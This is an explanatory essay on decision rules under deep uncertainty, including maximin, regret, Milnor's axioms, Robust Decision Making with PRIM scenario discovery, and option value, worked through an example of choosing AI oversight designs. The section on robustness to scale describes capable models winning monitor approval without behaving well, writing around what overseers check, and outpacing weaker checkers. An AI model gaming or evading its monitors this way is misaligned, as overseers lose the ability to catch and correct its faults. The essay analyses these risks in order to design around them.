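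Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics. He has shown formally that the formula, which looks for the worst case within each distance of the estimate, is a maximin problem. But the objection about the estimate matters more, since a rule can be useful whatever family it belongs to. If the company cannot tell whether the share of customers is nearer 25% or 40%, the robustness figures are little help. It would do better to find the share at which the choice changes, about 31% in this example, and then ask whether it knows enough to say if the true share is above or below that. Info-gap is more convincing when the estimate comes from measurement and the likely errors are moderate, as they might be for the running cost of a design that the company has already built on a small scale.

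### How an unbuilt design changes the choice

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose an engineer proposes Design D, which gives up on readable text and has instruments for monitoring the model's internal states. It scores 20 in future 1, 20 in future 2 and 90 in future 3. None of the rules above that use only the scores would choose D. But adding D raises the best available score in future 3 from 60 to 90, which adds 30 to the regret of A, B and C in that future.

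| Design | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Regret in future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 35 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 0 | 80 |

The company now builds C instead of A, although nothing about A or C has changed and it does not intend to build D. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault when he reviewed the rule in 1954. A manager who favours C could also manipulate the result by adding D to the list.

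A will perform equally well in future 3 whether or not somebody proposed D, so a company that cares about what its design achieves has no reason to consider D. A supporter of the rule might reply that D matters because it shows what the company could have achieved. If future 3 arrives and A fails, critics will point out that the company knew about D and turned it down. People do assign blame this way, so a company that wants to protect itself from blame has a reason to consider D.

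D can legitimately affect the choice in only one way. A working prototype might show that people can monitor internal states after all, which would improve Design B's prospects. In that case, the company should raise B's scores and apply its rule again.

Comparing designs two at a time avoids the problem in this example, since A has a smaller maximum regret than each of the other three. But paired comparisons can form a cycle. If three designs score (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A simpler precaution is to settle the list of designs before calculating any regrets, then repeat the calculation leaving out each losing design in turn to see whether the winner changes.

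### How the list of futures changes the choice

Adding a design changes the maximin choice only if the new design wins, but the choice is very sensitive to added futures. If the company had listed only futures 1 and 2, the worst scores for A, B and C would have been 60, 20 and 45, and it would have built A. With future 3 on the list, it builds C. Suppose somebody then adds future 4, a severe price war in which A scores 10, B scores 50 and C scores 15. The worst scores become 10, 20 and 15, so the company builds B, whether future 4 is about as likely as the others or a thousand times less likely.

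A person who uses maximin therefore still has to make judgements about probability, but only to decide whether each future is too far-fetched to include.

With equal weights, the choice depends on how the company divides the futures. If the company splits future 2 into two futures, one with a law and one with demands from customers or insurers, and keeps the same scores in both, the averages become about 66 for A, 50 for B and 49 for C. A replaces B as the choice because the company has described the same possibilities in more detail. The economist Ken Binmore considers this a fatal problem, since someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to give each half of a divided future as much weight as an undivided one.

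Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers a possible remedy: separating two futures only if some possible option would turn out differently in them. He admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of futures, because one can nearly always imagine an option that distinguishes two futures. The analysts in the Boston example divided the possible climates into two categories, by whether the reservoirs would meet the 95% standard. The division has an obvious purpose, but it is no reason to give each category a 50% chance.

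Helgeson points out that rules of this kind all start from a finished table and do little to help people draw it up. A company can at least redraw its table in two or three reasonable ways. If B wins only when future 2 is a single column, the company's preference for B depends on an arbitrary division.

### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor showed that no rule can avoid all of these faults. In his RAND memorandum *Games Against Nature* (1951), he examined decision rules using axioms, which here are conditions that a good rule ought to satisfy. In a 1954 chapter with the same title, he set out ten axioms and checked the rules of Laplace, Wald, Hurwicz and Savage against each.

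All four rules satisfy six of the axioms and differ on the other four. They rank every design, and the ranking doesn't depend on the order in which the company lists designs or futures, or on the unit and zero point of the scale. A design that is better than another in every future ranks above it. If one design ranks strictly above another throughout a series of ever smaller changes, their order does not reverse at the limit. Adding a design that is no better than an existing one in any future does not change how the existing designs are ranked.

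| Axiom | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a design does not change the order of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same bonus to every design in one future changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting a future into identical copies changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If two designs are equally good, a coin toss between them is no worse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

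To illustrate the axiom about bonuses, suppose a government promises a grant that would add 30 points to every design's score in future 3. The worst scores are now 55 for A, 20 for B and 45 for C, so the maximin choice changes from C to A, even though the grant favours none of the designs and seems irrelevant to the choice.

Milnor proved that equal weights is the only rule that ranks every design, treats all futures alike, ranks one design above another if it is better in every future, and keeps the same ranking of existing designs when a new design is added or when every design gains the same bonus in one future. These are five of the ten axioms. Equal weights fails another, because splitting one future into two can change its ranking, so no rule meets all ten.

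Someone might accept this and simply give up the axiom about bonuses, which is the least obvious of them. Gustafsson shows that this does not remove the conflict if one slightly strengthens the principle that better designs should win. His version says that a design should win if it is at least as good as its rival in every future and better in at least one. The proof is short:

1. One design scores 2 and 1 in two futures, and another scores 1 and 2. Treating the futures alike makes them equally good.
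2. Split the second future in two. The designs now score (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and if splitting changes nothing, they are still equally good.
3. Add a third design that scores (2, 2, 1). It has the same scores as (1, 2, 2) in a different order, so these two are equally good.
4. If added designs don't affect the order of the others, it follows that (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) are equally good. But (2, 2, 1) is better in the second future and no worse in the others.

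Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide the futures, so this dependence cannot be a reason to reject only equal weights. He is right that Binmore's objection proves too much. But a company that uses equal weights still has a problem, because its answer depends on how it divides the futures.

Hurwicz had found a related result in 1951 and later refined it with Kenneth Arrow. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof. If a rule's rankings are consistent, satisfy a weak form of dominance, and don't change when futures are relabelled or when one future is split into several with the same scores, then the rule can depend only on each design's best and worst scores. Suppose one design scores 1 in 99 futures and 0 in the last, while another scores 0 in the first 99 and 1 in the last. Any such rule ranks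 the two equally. Most people would prefer the first design, but Hurwicz could answer that they are assuming 99 futures are likelier than one. A person who knew nothing at all could merge the 99 into a single future, and each design would then score 1 in one future and 0 in the other.

That answer is consistent, but it assumes a degree of ignorance that developers hardly ever have. A company usually has some idea whether a price war is more likely than a new law, even if it can't defend exact probabilities. It therefore has good reason to drop the axiom that requires treating the futures alike, and to state what it does know about them.

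### The case for a single set of probabilities

A Bayesian would go further and have the company choose by expected score under a single set of probabilities, called a prior. The running example gives a strong argument for this. Suppose the company tosses a fair coin and builds A if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. Its expected score is 80 in future 1, 55 in future 2 and 42.5 in future 3. That is better than C in every future, so under any prior, either A or B has a higher expected score than C. No prior could therefore justify choosing C, yet maximin leads to that choice, as does minimax regret once D is on the list.

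The obvious objection is that the company will build either A or B and get that design's score, which could be 20, rather than the average of the two. If any score below 30 would bankrupt the company, C is the only design sure to keep it in business, and the coin toss could still bankrupt it.

A Bayesian can accommodate this by correcting the scores. If bankruptcy is as bad as a score of −100, A's 25 and B's 20 both become −100, and the equally weighted averages are about 17 for A, 20 for B and 50 for C, so the Bayesian also chooses C. This is a good answer if the company can say how bad bankruptcy would be. Some of maximin's appeal therefore comes from scores that understate disasters.

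The Bayesian's other main argument is that people who use non-Bayesian rules can make inconsistent choices over time. For example, a company using minimax regret starts work on C while D is on its list. The engineer who proposed D then resigns, D is no longer available, and under the rule the company should switch to A. If a replacement engineer revives D, the company should switch back to C. It could pay for both changes without learning anything about the futures.

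Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has a less obvious problem. Suppose everyone agrees that future 1 has a 60% chance, but they disagree about how the other 40% divides between futures 2 and 3. A study due next month will show whether future 3 will happen. If so, the company will build D, which scores 90 in that future. If not, it will build A or B, and it wants to plan for that case now.

With A in the plan, the expected score is 72 however the 40% is split between futures 2 and 3, because A scores 90 in future 2 and D scores 90 in future 3. With B in the plan, the expected score could be as low as 68, if the whole 40% belongs to future 2. The company therefore plans to build A. The study then rules out future 3, and the company revises each of its possible probabilities in the standard way, so the chance of future 2 could now be anything from 0 to 40%. A's expected score could be as low as 60,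 if future 1 is certain, while B's is still at least 68. The company builds B instead, even though its plan already covered this result.

The reversal happens because D had hedged A. With both in place, the split of the 40% between futures 2 and 3 didn't matter, but the study removed half of the hedge. A company with a single prior would not change its mind. For example, if it gave 20% each to futures 2 and 3, it would prefer B both before and after the study.

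The company can stick to its original plan, but its managers will then have to build A even though B ranks higher under their own rule. They could instead foresee the switch and plan to build B from the beginning, which avoids any surprise but gives up the guaranteed 72. The company could also choose the set of probabilities so that reversals can't occur, by specifying the range for the study's result separately from the range for what follows it. In this example, the chance of future 1 would then have to range from 36% to 100%, so the company would have to discard the one probability that everyone had agreed on.

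Each of these replies has drawbacks, and the objection is serious for a company that expects to revise its design as it learns. It is much weaker against a single choice that nobody will revisit. Consistency also does not make a prior accurate. A company convinced that nobody will ever require readable reasoning will build B without changing its mind, and may still go out of business if readable reasoning is later required.

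Savage, whose theory usually underpins the Bayesian view, accepted that it had limits. Ferguson, Drobac and Bryden (2023) explain his distinction between small and large worlds in *Solving Tomorrow's Design Challenges Requires New Tools for Large World Decision-Making*, using a summary by Binmore. In a small world, a person can list every outcome in advance, so it is "feasible always to look before you leap". Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every decision this way.

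Ferguson and colleagues also asked 171 engineering students to choose between two light sources for a medical device, giving them all the costs and probabilities. An LED was the better option according to the calculation, but only 98 students chose it. In their explanations, 89 students raised matters that the problem didn't mention, such as regulatory testing or the value of the LED in later products. A Bayesian could fairly object that the study doesn't show how students should choose. But regulatory testing matters for a medical device, and the students were right to notice its omission. A company's table of three futures will also omit relevant considerations, and assigning probabilities to those futures won't add them.

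### Which rule suits which stakes

When a loss would be ruinous and irreversible, the company should first decide which results it could not survive, or could not justify inflicting on others, and discard every design that might produce one in a credible future. It can then choose among the remaining designs with a less cautious rule. This is usually better than using maximin throughout, which gives up good results for a slightly higher minimum even when none of the minimums is dangerous. If no design passes this test, maximin is a reasonable way to limit the damage, although the company should also consider not building anything yet.

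This advice depends on what counts as a "credible" catastrophe, since a determined critic can imagine one for any design. The same standard of evidence should apply to catastrophes whether they count against A or B, so that meeting the threshold doesn't depend on how imaginative each team is.

When losses are small and the company makes many similar choices, it should use averages. Suppose it makes 100 separate choices with the scores in the table, and each future occurs about a third of the time. Choosing B every time would score about 6,000 points in total. Choosing C, the maximin choice, would score about 5,000, and the losses it avoided would be small. As the company makes more choices, it can also replace the equal weights with the frequencies it has seen. But the losses average out only if the choices do not all depend on the same event. Selling Design B in 100 countries spreads the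 risk very little if one flaw in latent reasoning would affect all of them.

Regret is more useful to groups whose members have to justify a choice to each other. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends Savage's rule for elected decision-makers, who may have to defend their choices afterwards, and notes that RAND policy analysts use it often. This is teaching advice, not experimental evidence, but the reasoning is plausible. People who lose an argument often want to know how much worse off the decision could leave them, which regret expresses as a number.

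The three departments can apply the same idea to their own probabilities. Finance expects 76 points from B, its favourite, and 59 from A, so it would give up 17 points if they built A. The research team would give up 15, and the safety team would give up nothing because it already prefers A. By its own estimate, the safety team would give up 27 points if they built B and 23 if they built C. The largest loss to any department is therefore smallest with A, and each department can check this without accepting anyone else's probabilities. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the same figures lead to C, because the rule maximises the lowest expected score and ignores how much each department expected from its favourite design. Before they see the results, the departments should decide whether they care more about the lowest expected score or the largest loss. They should also agree on the list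 of designs by then, so that nobody can change the answer by proposing a Design D.

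## Stress-testing candidate designs over many futures

A table with three futures is easy to fill in by hand, but it can miss failures that happen only when several modest problems coincide. Agents might work slightly longer between reviews than the company planned, their text might be slightly less informative, and reviewers might have slightly less time to read it. Each change seems too small for its own column, but together they could make Design A unsafe. A computer can check thousands of such combinations. Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed in the 1990s and early 2000s, is a procedure for doing this and using the results to improve a design.

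Most quantitative planning starts with a forecast and looks for the plan that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe Robust Decision Making as running the analysis backwards, because it starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which the plan fails. The steps are roughly these:

1. The people involved set up the problem, for example with the XLRM scheme, and agree on what counts as failure.
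2. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of futures by varying the uncertainties together, and calculates how each design performs in each future.
3. Analysts search the results for a short description of the conditions under which a design fails.
4. The designers change the design to cope with those conditions, or decide that another design handles them better.
5. They test the revised design in the same way, and stop when they would rather accept the remaining failures than pay to remove them.

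In 2007 RAND applied these steps with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan called for increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but it did not account for climate change. The analysts simulated the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200. The analysts varied six quantities, but high costs depended on three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

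The agency then considered revisions. One kept the same early investments but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. More recycling and more storage for dry years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose that version. Making every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. All these figures come from the simulation that the analysts used to find the weakness, so they are good evidence that the agency fixed the problem in the model but weaker evidence about what its customers will pay in 2030.

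### Errors in the model

The procedure grew partly out of an argument about models that nobody could check. In 1982, while British ships were sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues in combat simulation to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that the simulations were for insight. The sceptics reasonably wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

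RAND eventually chose to use a model to work out what follows from each set of assumptions, without claiming that any one set is true. Analysts can handle doubts about numbers by varying them, but a wrong equation stays wrong in every run. Suppose the company's simulation assumes that overseers always catch more faults when they have more text to read. If agents can learn to write around whatever the overseers look for, all 1,000 simulated futures will contain the same mistake. The competing versions of each relationship under R help here, because the computer can vary them along with the numbers.

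Sampling more futures won't add a variable that the simulation leaves out. For example, a simulation of OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test could not have shown the agents coordinating if every run assumed they stayed isolated.

Analysts can at least search for futures that contradict their conclusions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a climate study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two. A search program picked 1,611 futures to represent the full range of the model, and the analysts concentrated on the five uncertain quantities that mattered most. The combined policy did best over most of that range. They then searched the rest of the model for counterexamples and found none. This is a useful precaution, but it finds only surprises that the model can produce.

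### Finding the conditions for failure

Suppose the company simulates Design A in 1,000 futures that differ in six uncertain quantities. It counts the design as failing if overseers catch fewer than 90% of the agents' serious faults or if the product loses money. Design A fails in 200 futures. A list of 200 failures is hard to act on, so the analysts summarise it using scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines scenarios more narrowly than usual, as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

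The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which searches for a "box", a set of upper and lower limits on some of the uncertain quantities. The box starts with all 1,000 futures, of which 20% are failures. The program tries cutting a thin slice, say a tenth of the futures, from the top or bottom of each quantity's range, so six quantities give 12 possible cuts. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If that slice holds 100 futures, two of them failures, the remaining box has 198 failures in 900 futures, or 22%. The program repeats this many times, and the method is called "patient" because each cut is small. At the end, the program checks whether putting any slices back would improve the box.

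Suppose the analysts choose a box with two limits: the text reveals fewer than 60% of serious faults, and agents work for more than eight hours between human reviews. The box holds 180 futures, and Design A fails in 150 of them. Analysts describe the fit with two figures:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75%

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box = 150 / 180 = 83%

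Coverage is low when many failures fall outside the box, and density is low when the box includes many futures in which the design works. The failure rate outside the box is also useful. Here the design fails in 50 of those 820 futures, or 6%, so the two conditions separate the failures well, although those 50 need another explanation.

ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, explain that analysts have to trade these figures against each other and against how easily people can understand the box. Widening the limits generally increases coverage but reduces density. Adding more limits or more boxes can improve both, but a designer will struggle to use a rule with nine conditions. They cite advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with limits on two or three quantities.

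*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the free EMA Workbench software library, demonstrates this trade-off on data from a 2010 study by Bryant and Lempert. The data contain 882 simulated cases with nine uncertain quantities, mostly about biofuels, and the search had to find limits on these quantities that separate the 89 relevant cases from the rest. One box held 45 cases, all relevant, so its density was 100%, but its coverage was only 51% and it required limits on six quantities. A looser box with limits on four quantities held 67 relevant cases and 20 others, for a coverage of 75% and a density of 77%.

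The guide then checks whether those four limits could be due to chance in the sample. In ten searches on resampled data, three of the limits appeared every time and the fourth appeared nine times. A significance test also gave little support for the fourth. Dropping it raised coverage to 76% and lowered density to 72%, and the lower density seems acceptable for a simpler rule. The program could not find a good second box for the remaining 21 cases. Analysts should report such unexplained cases, because a clear account of three-quarters of the failures can easily make people forget the rest.

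PRIM also has trouble when failure depends on how two quantities compare. Design A might fail whenever the model is far more capable than the program that monitors its text, however capable either one is. On a chart of the two capabilities, those failures lie on one side of a diagonal line, so a box with vertical and horizontal sides fits them badly. Ter Horst and his co-authors tested an algorithm that can make slanted cuts. On eight artificial shapes, it did not outperform the established methods. Rules based on slanted cuts are also harder to explain. If the designers suspect such a relationship, they can add the difference between the two capabilities to the data as another quantity.

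PRIM is also a hill-climbing method, as Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*. At each point it takes whichever next step looks best, so it can settle on a box that is better than its close neighbours but worse than one it would have reached by a different route. Repeating the search on varied data, as in the biofuel example, offers some protection.

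### What a designer does with a box

The designers of Design A now know to concentrate on long unsupervised tasks with uninformative text. They could require a review every four hours, or add checks on the agents' actions that don't rely on the text. Suppose they choose the checks and run the 1,000 futures again. The checks prevent 120 of the 150 failures in the box, but their cost causes failures in 15 futures where the product previously made a small profit. The revised design fails in 95 futures instead of 200. If another search showed that the 15 new failures all involve a price war, the designers could try making the checks cheaper.

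They may also decide to leave the design alone because the box is too unlikely to justify the expense. Say the original Design A scores 70 on average outside the box and 20 inside it, and the revised design scores 65 outside and 55 inside. If *p* is the probability that the true future lies in the box, the revised design has the higher expected score when

55*p* + 65(1 − *p*) > 20*p* + 70(1 − *p*)

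which is true when *p* is above 12.5%. The three departments may disagree about nearly everything else, but if each of them thinks the probability is more than 12.5%, they should all prefer the revised design. (The averages inside and outside the box still depend on how the analysts sampled the futures, so the company should try a few alternatives before relying on that figure.)

A search can also reveal that an argument depends on an assumption neither side has examined. When the US Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of simulated cases. Two of them mattered most to whether the guarantee saved taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for anyway. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget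 Office had both assumed that Congress would pay for none, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that both agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any other share. Congress renewed the guarantee, although we can't tell from RAND's own account how much its analysis influenced that decision. The company's finance department might similarly find that its case for Design B holds only if the chance of a record-keeping law is almost exactly zero.

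### Counting failures and probability

The share of futures in which a design fails depends on the ranges that the analysts chose, so Design A's 200 failures in 1,000 futures do not show that it has a 20% chance of failing. Suppose, more simply, that the design fails whenever the text reveals fewer than 20% of faults. It fails in a fifth of the futures if the analysts sample that percentage evenly between 0 and 100%, but the same design fails in two-fifths if they sample evenly between 0 and 50%.

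Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this is a problem for the whole approach. Its advocates reject a single set of probabilities because the evidence doesn't support one, but they then prefer a plan that does well in more futures. To say that one set of futures is larger than another, they need a measure, and that measure behaves very much like a probability. Exactly one of the futures will happen, so it is hard to see what else the measure could be.

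One reply is to count probability distributions instead of futures. An analyst would list the distributions that the evidence allows and choose a plan with an acceptable expected result under most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad say this might escape the objection if the distributions are not rival candidates for a single correct answer, since the share of distributions favouring a plan would then not be the chance of anything. But they note that advocates often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct answer. In that case the analyst ought to average over the candidates. For example, someone who thinks a law's chance of passing is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should treat it as 40%.

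The objection holds for rankings by number of failures, such as the water study's comparison of 120 failures with 25. It applies much less to the search for conditions that cause failure. In the simple example, Design A starts to fail at 20% under both ranges, and a designer can act on that limit without deciding how likely it is. A revision that removes some failures and adds none is also an improvement whatever the probabilities. The company needs probabilities because it has to weigh the 15 new failures in a price war against the 120 it prevented.

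Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that accepting any plan that is good enough in enough futures would permit a plan that is worse than another in every future. The company can avoid this by discarding such designs first, as it did before applying the simple decision rules.

### Evidence that the approach helps

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested several approaches on a simulated lake. People want to keep polluting the lake, but beyond some unknown threshold it becomes eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients and overgrown with algae), possibly for good. The study compared a strategy that maximises expected utility, one based on the precautionary principle, and three ways of being robust: giving up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open.

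The three robust approaches favoured similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of alternatives is rich enough. A company that compares only Designs A, B and C might find that none of them is robust, which is a good reason to put effort into revising designs and inventing new ones.

Other comparisons have found less agreement between measures of robustness. Suppose one design misses its target by 5 points in 100 futures out of 1,000, and another misses by 50 points in 60. The second design fails less often, but its average shortfall over all 1,000 futures is 3 points, compared with 0.5 for the first. Herman and colleagues found in 2015, in a study of four North Carolina cities that share water supplies, that the choice of measure could lead planners to substantially different plans.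 Giuliani and Castelletti reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about how to operate Lake Como in Italy. In 2018 McPhail and colleagues traced such disagreements to whether a measure uses raw performance or regret, which futures it includes, and how it combines the results.

The choice of measure may therefore still matter, despite the lake result. The company should calculate two or three measures and, if they rank the designs differently, look at the futures that cause the difference. The ranking may well depend on how bad a large failure would be, which the managers can discuss directly.

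People may even disagree about what the problem is, but ordinary decision tools assume that everyone frames it the same way. In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) returned to the lake model to demonstrate Robust Decision Making for such disagreements. For example, the finance department may see the choice between A and B as a question of price, while the safety team sees it as one of oversight. They can run the same simulation with separate definitions of failure and check whether one revision would satisfy both.

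None of these studies shows that people choose better when they have seen the results. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, ran an experiment on a related question. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainties significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

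This is decent evidence that the presentation affects the choice. It doesn't show that the choice improves, because the researchers measured how often people picked robust strategies, which wouldn't persuade someone who thinks robustness is the wrong goal. Extra attention to the worst case can also lead people towards something like maximin, which is overly cautious. An agency that adopts a robust plan for 2050 won't know for decades whether it worked, and Mogensen and Thorstad reasonably conclude that the methods are too new to have a track record.

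### Robustness to scale

Unlike water planners, a company designing AI also has to consider uncertainty about how capable the system itself will be. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed checking whether a safety design would still work if the system were much more capable than expected, much less capable, or more capable than the parts of the design meant to keep it in check.

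To test a design against much greater capability, one can imagine the system achieving whatever its training rewards as fully as possible. If the company rewards Design A for producing text that a monitor approves of, the most successful model always wins approval but may not behave well. A weak model might never discover how to get approval without behaving well. Design C has a related problem, because a sufficiently capable model might do serious harm within a number of loops that would be safe to allow today's models.

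Lower capability causes trouble when a safeguard depends on the system's own competence. An agent can stop and ask for help when a task becomes dangerous only if it recognises the danger. A company might also plan to have AI review agents' long tasks because people have no time to check them. If the reviewing model turns out worse than expected and the agents are already in use, nobody will be checking their work properly.

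When one part of a system checks another, their relative capability matters. Suppose one model proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them. If the company improves only the proposer, the proposer may find plans that pass because the checker misses their flaws. Design A is exposed to this risk if a small, cheap program monitors the text of a much larger model, and companies have a financial incentive to build it that way.

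A design that fails one of these tests may still be worth using. Like Shah and colleagues, the company can leave much more capable systems for later, provided it can tell when it is approaching the limit. The test also needs an upper bound on capability to distinguish one design from another, because practically any safeguard fails against a system of unlimited ability. The company could vary the capability of the model and of its overseer separately in the simulation, setting each to a quarter of the expected level, the expected level, or four times that level. A team that varied "AI progress" as a single quantity would test only three of the nine combinations, those in which the model and its overseer are at the same multiple of their expected levels.

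### The record in AI

People have proposed these methods for AI more often than they have used them. A series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum introduces them to AI governance researchers. Its author suggests simulating developers, users and regulators as separate agents, then searching for policies that do well over many futures. The author also sketches models of fairness and of existential risk, and calls them rough and preliminary. In 2026 another writer proposed open-source software and a consultancy to help think tanks test their plans in tens of thousands of futures. The writer knew of no one doing this for AI governance.

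Both proposals are for testing policies, and there appears to be no published study that applies the whole procedure to competing AI architectures. A company that tried would find it harder than the water agency did. RAND could use an established platform for modelling water systems and draw on long experience of how rain reaches an aquifer. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an overseer's chance of catching a fault changes as a model does less of its reasoning in text. The company would have to guess at that relationship, which matters most, and thousands of runs could make the guess look more scientific than it is.

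The company can partly avoid this by replacing simulated futures with real experiments on small models. Three model sizes, three monitor sizes and two kinds of task give 18 combinations for each design, or 54 for all three designs. That is far too few for PRIM to find a subtle box, but it may be enough to see whether Design A loses its advantage in oversight as the model outgrows its monitor. The results might not hold for a model a thousand times larger, so the company would have to repeat the most worrying combinations as it scaled up.

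## What it is worth to choose later

Decision rules and stress tests help a company pick a design when it has to commit now. Sometimes the company can instead leave part of the choice open until it learns more. The value of being able to wait is called option value. Keeping a choice open usually costs money, so the company has to compare the option value with that cost.

### The hidden cost of an irreversible step

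Economists first worked out the value of choosing later for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when it can't be restored afterwards and its value is still uncertain. Claude Henry published much the same argument that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short two-period derivation.

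The owner either develops the land now, which settles the matter for good, or preserves it and chooses again in the second period. By then the owner will know θ, which stands for everything that affects the later benefits. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and let E mean the average over the possible values of θ. An owner who develops now expects

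B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

An owner who preserves the land and chooses again after learning θ expects

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

But many cost-benefit studies replace each uncertain benefit with its average, as Fisher admits he used to do himself. They credit preservation with only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The second figure is never smaller than the third, because an owner who picks the better use in each case does at least as well on average as one who picks a single use for every case. The difference is called the quasi-option value. An owner who develops now loses this value, so a study that uses only averages overstates the value of that irreversible step.

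Even a company that doesn't mind risk and cares only about its average result gains from choosing after it has learned something. The OECD lists three necessary conditions for this gain: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A company that will know no more next year than it does today has no reason of this kind to wait.

### Waiting to invest

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck asked a similar question about a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see how prices change. They compared its position to owning a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Their option value is how much better a firm does if it can wait than if it must invest now or never.

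Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two values differ, although Fisher had argued that they are formally the same. Fisher compared waiting with a plan that ignores learning but can still invest later, whereas Dixit and Pindyck compared it with having only one chance to invest. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) illustrates the difference with a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. A firm that waits a period learns the return and invests only if it is 4. However, later gains are worth less than immediate ones. The figures below use two possible discounts.

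| | Later gains worth 90% | Later gains worth 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, without learning | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wait and learn | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 0.35 | 0 |

The quasi-option value is what learning adds if the firm waits, and it is positive in both columns. In the second column the firm should still invest now, because investing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify delay. Dixit and Pindyck's figure, unlike the quasi-option value, already subtracts what the firm could have earned by going ahead, so a manager who hears that "waiting has option value" should ask which value the speaker means. In this example waiting is better only if later gains keep more than two-thirds of their value.

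### The break-even price for the three designs

The same reasoning applies to Designs A, B and C. Suppose for now that the three futures are equally likely. A company that knew the future before choosing would build B in future 1 (scoring 100), A in future 2 (90) and B in future 3 (60), for an average of 83.3. The best fixed design is B, which averages 60. Full flexibility is therefore worth at most 23.3 points.

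Design F is the flexible alternative. The company prepares the data and software for both A and B, waits until it knows which future it is in, and then completes whichever design suits. If the extra preparation and the delay lower the score by 15 points in every future, F scores 85, 75 and 45. Its average is 68.3, which is 8.3 points higher than B's. F also wins under the more cautious rules. Its worst score is 45, compared with 40 for C, and its largest regret is 15, compared with 40 for A.

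To get this benefit, the company only needs to learn whether somebody will require readable reasoning, because B is best in both future 1 and future 3. It should spend its research money on that question. A study that could distinguish future 1 from future 3 but gave no information about future 2 would be worth much less than it might appear.

The evidence has to be reliable, though. Suppose the company must choose using only a forecast of whether future 2 will happen, and the forecast is right a fraction *r* of the time in either case. If the company follows the forecast, it gets an average of 35 + 48.3*r* before paying for flexibility. If *r* is 80%, this comes to about 73.7, so flexibility is worth 13.7, less than the 15 it costs. The forecast has to be right at least 83% of the time for F to be better than B.

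Equal weights are hard to defend, so let *p* be the probability of future 2 and split the rest equally between the other two. With reliable learning, the expected scores are

A: 42.5 + 47.5*p*

B: 80 − 60*p*

F: 65 + 10*p*

F beats B when *p* is above about 0.21 and beats A when *p* is below 0.60. (It beats C at any *p*.) The range depends on the price:

| Price of flexibility | F is best when *p* is between |
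|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.07 and 0.87 |
| 10 points | 0.14 and 0.73 |
| 15 points | 0.21 and 0.60 |
| 20 points | 0.29 and 0.47 |
| 25 points | never |

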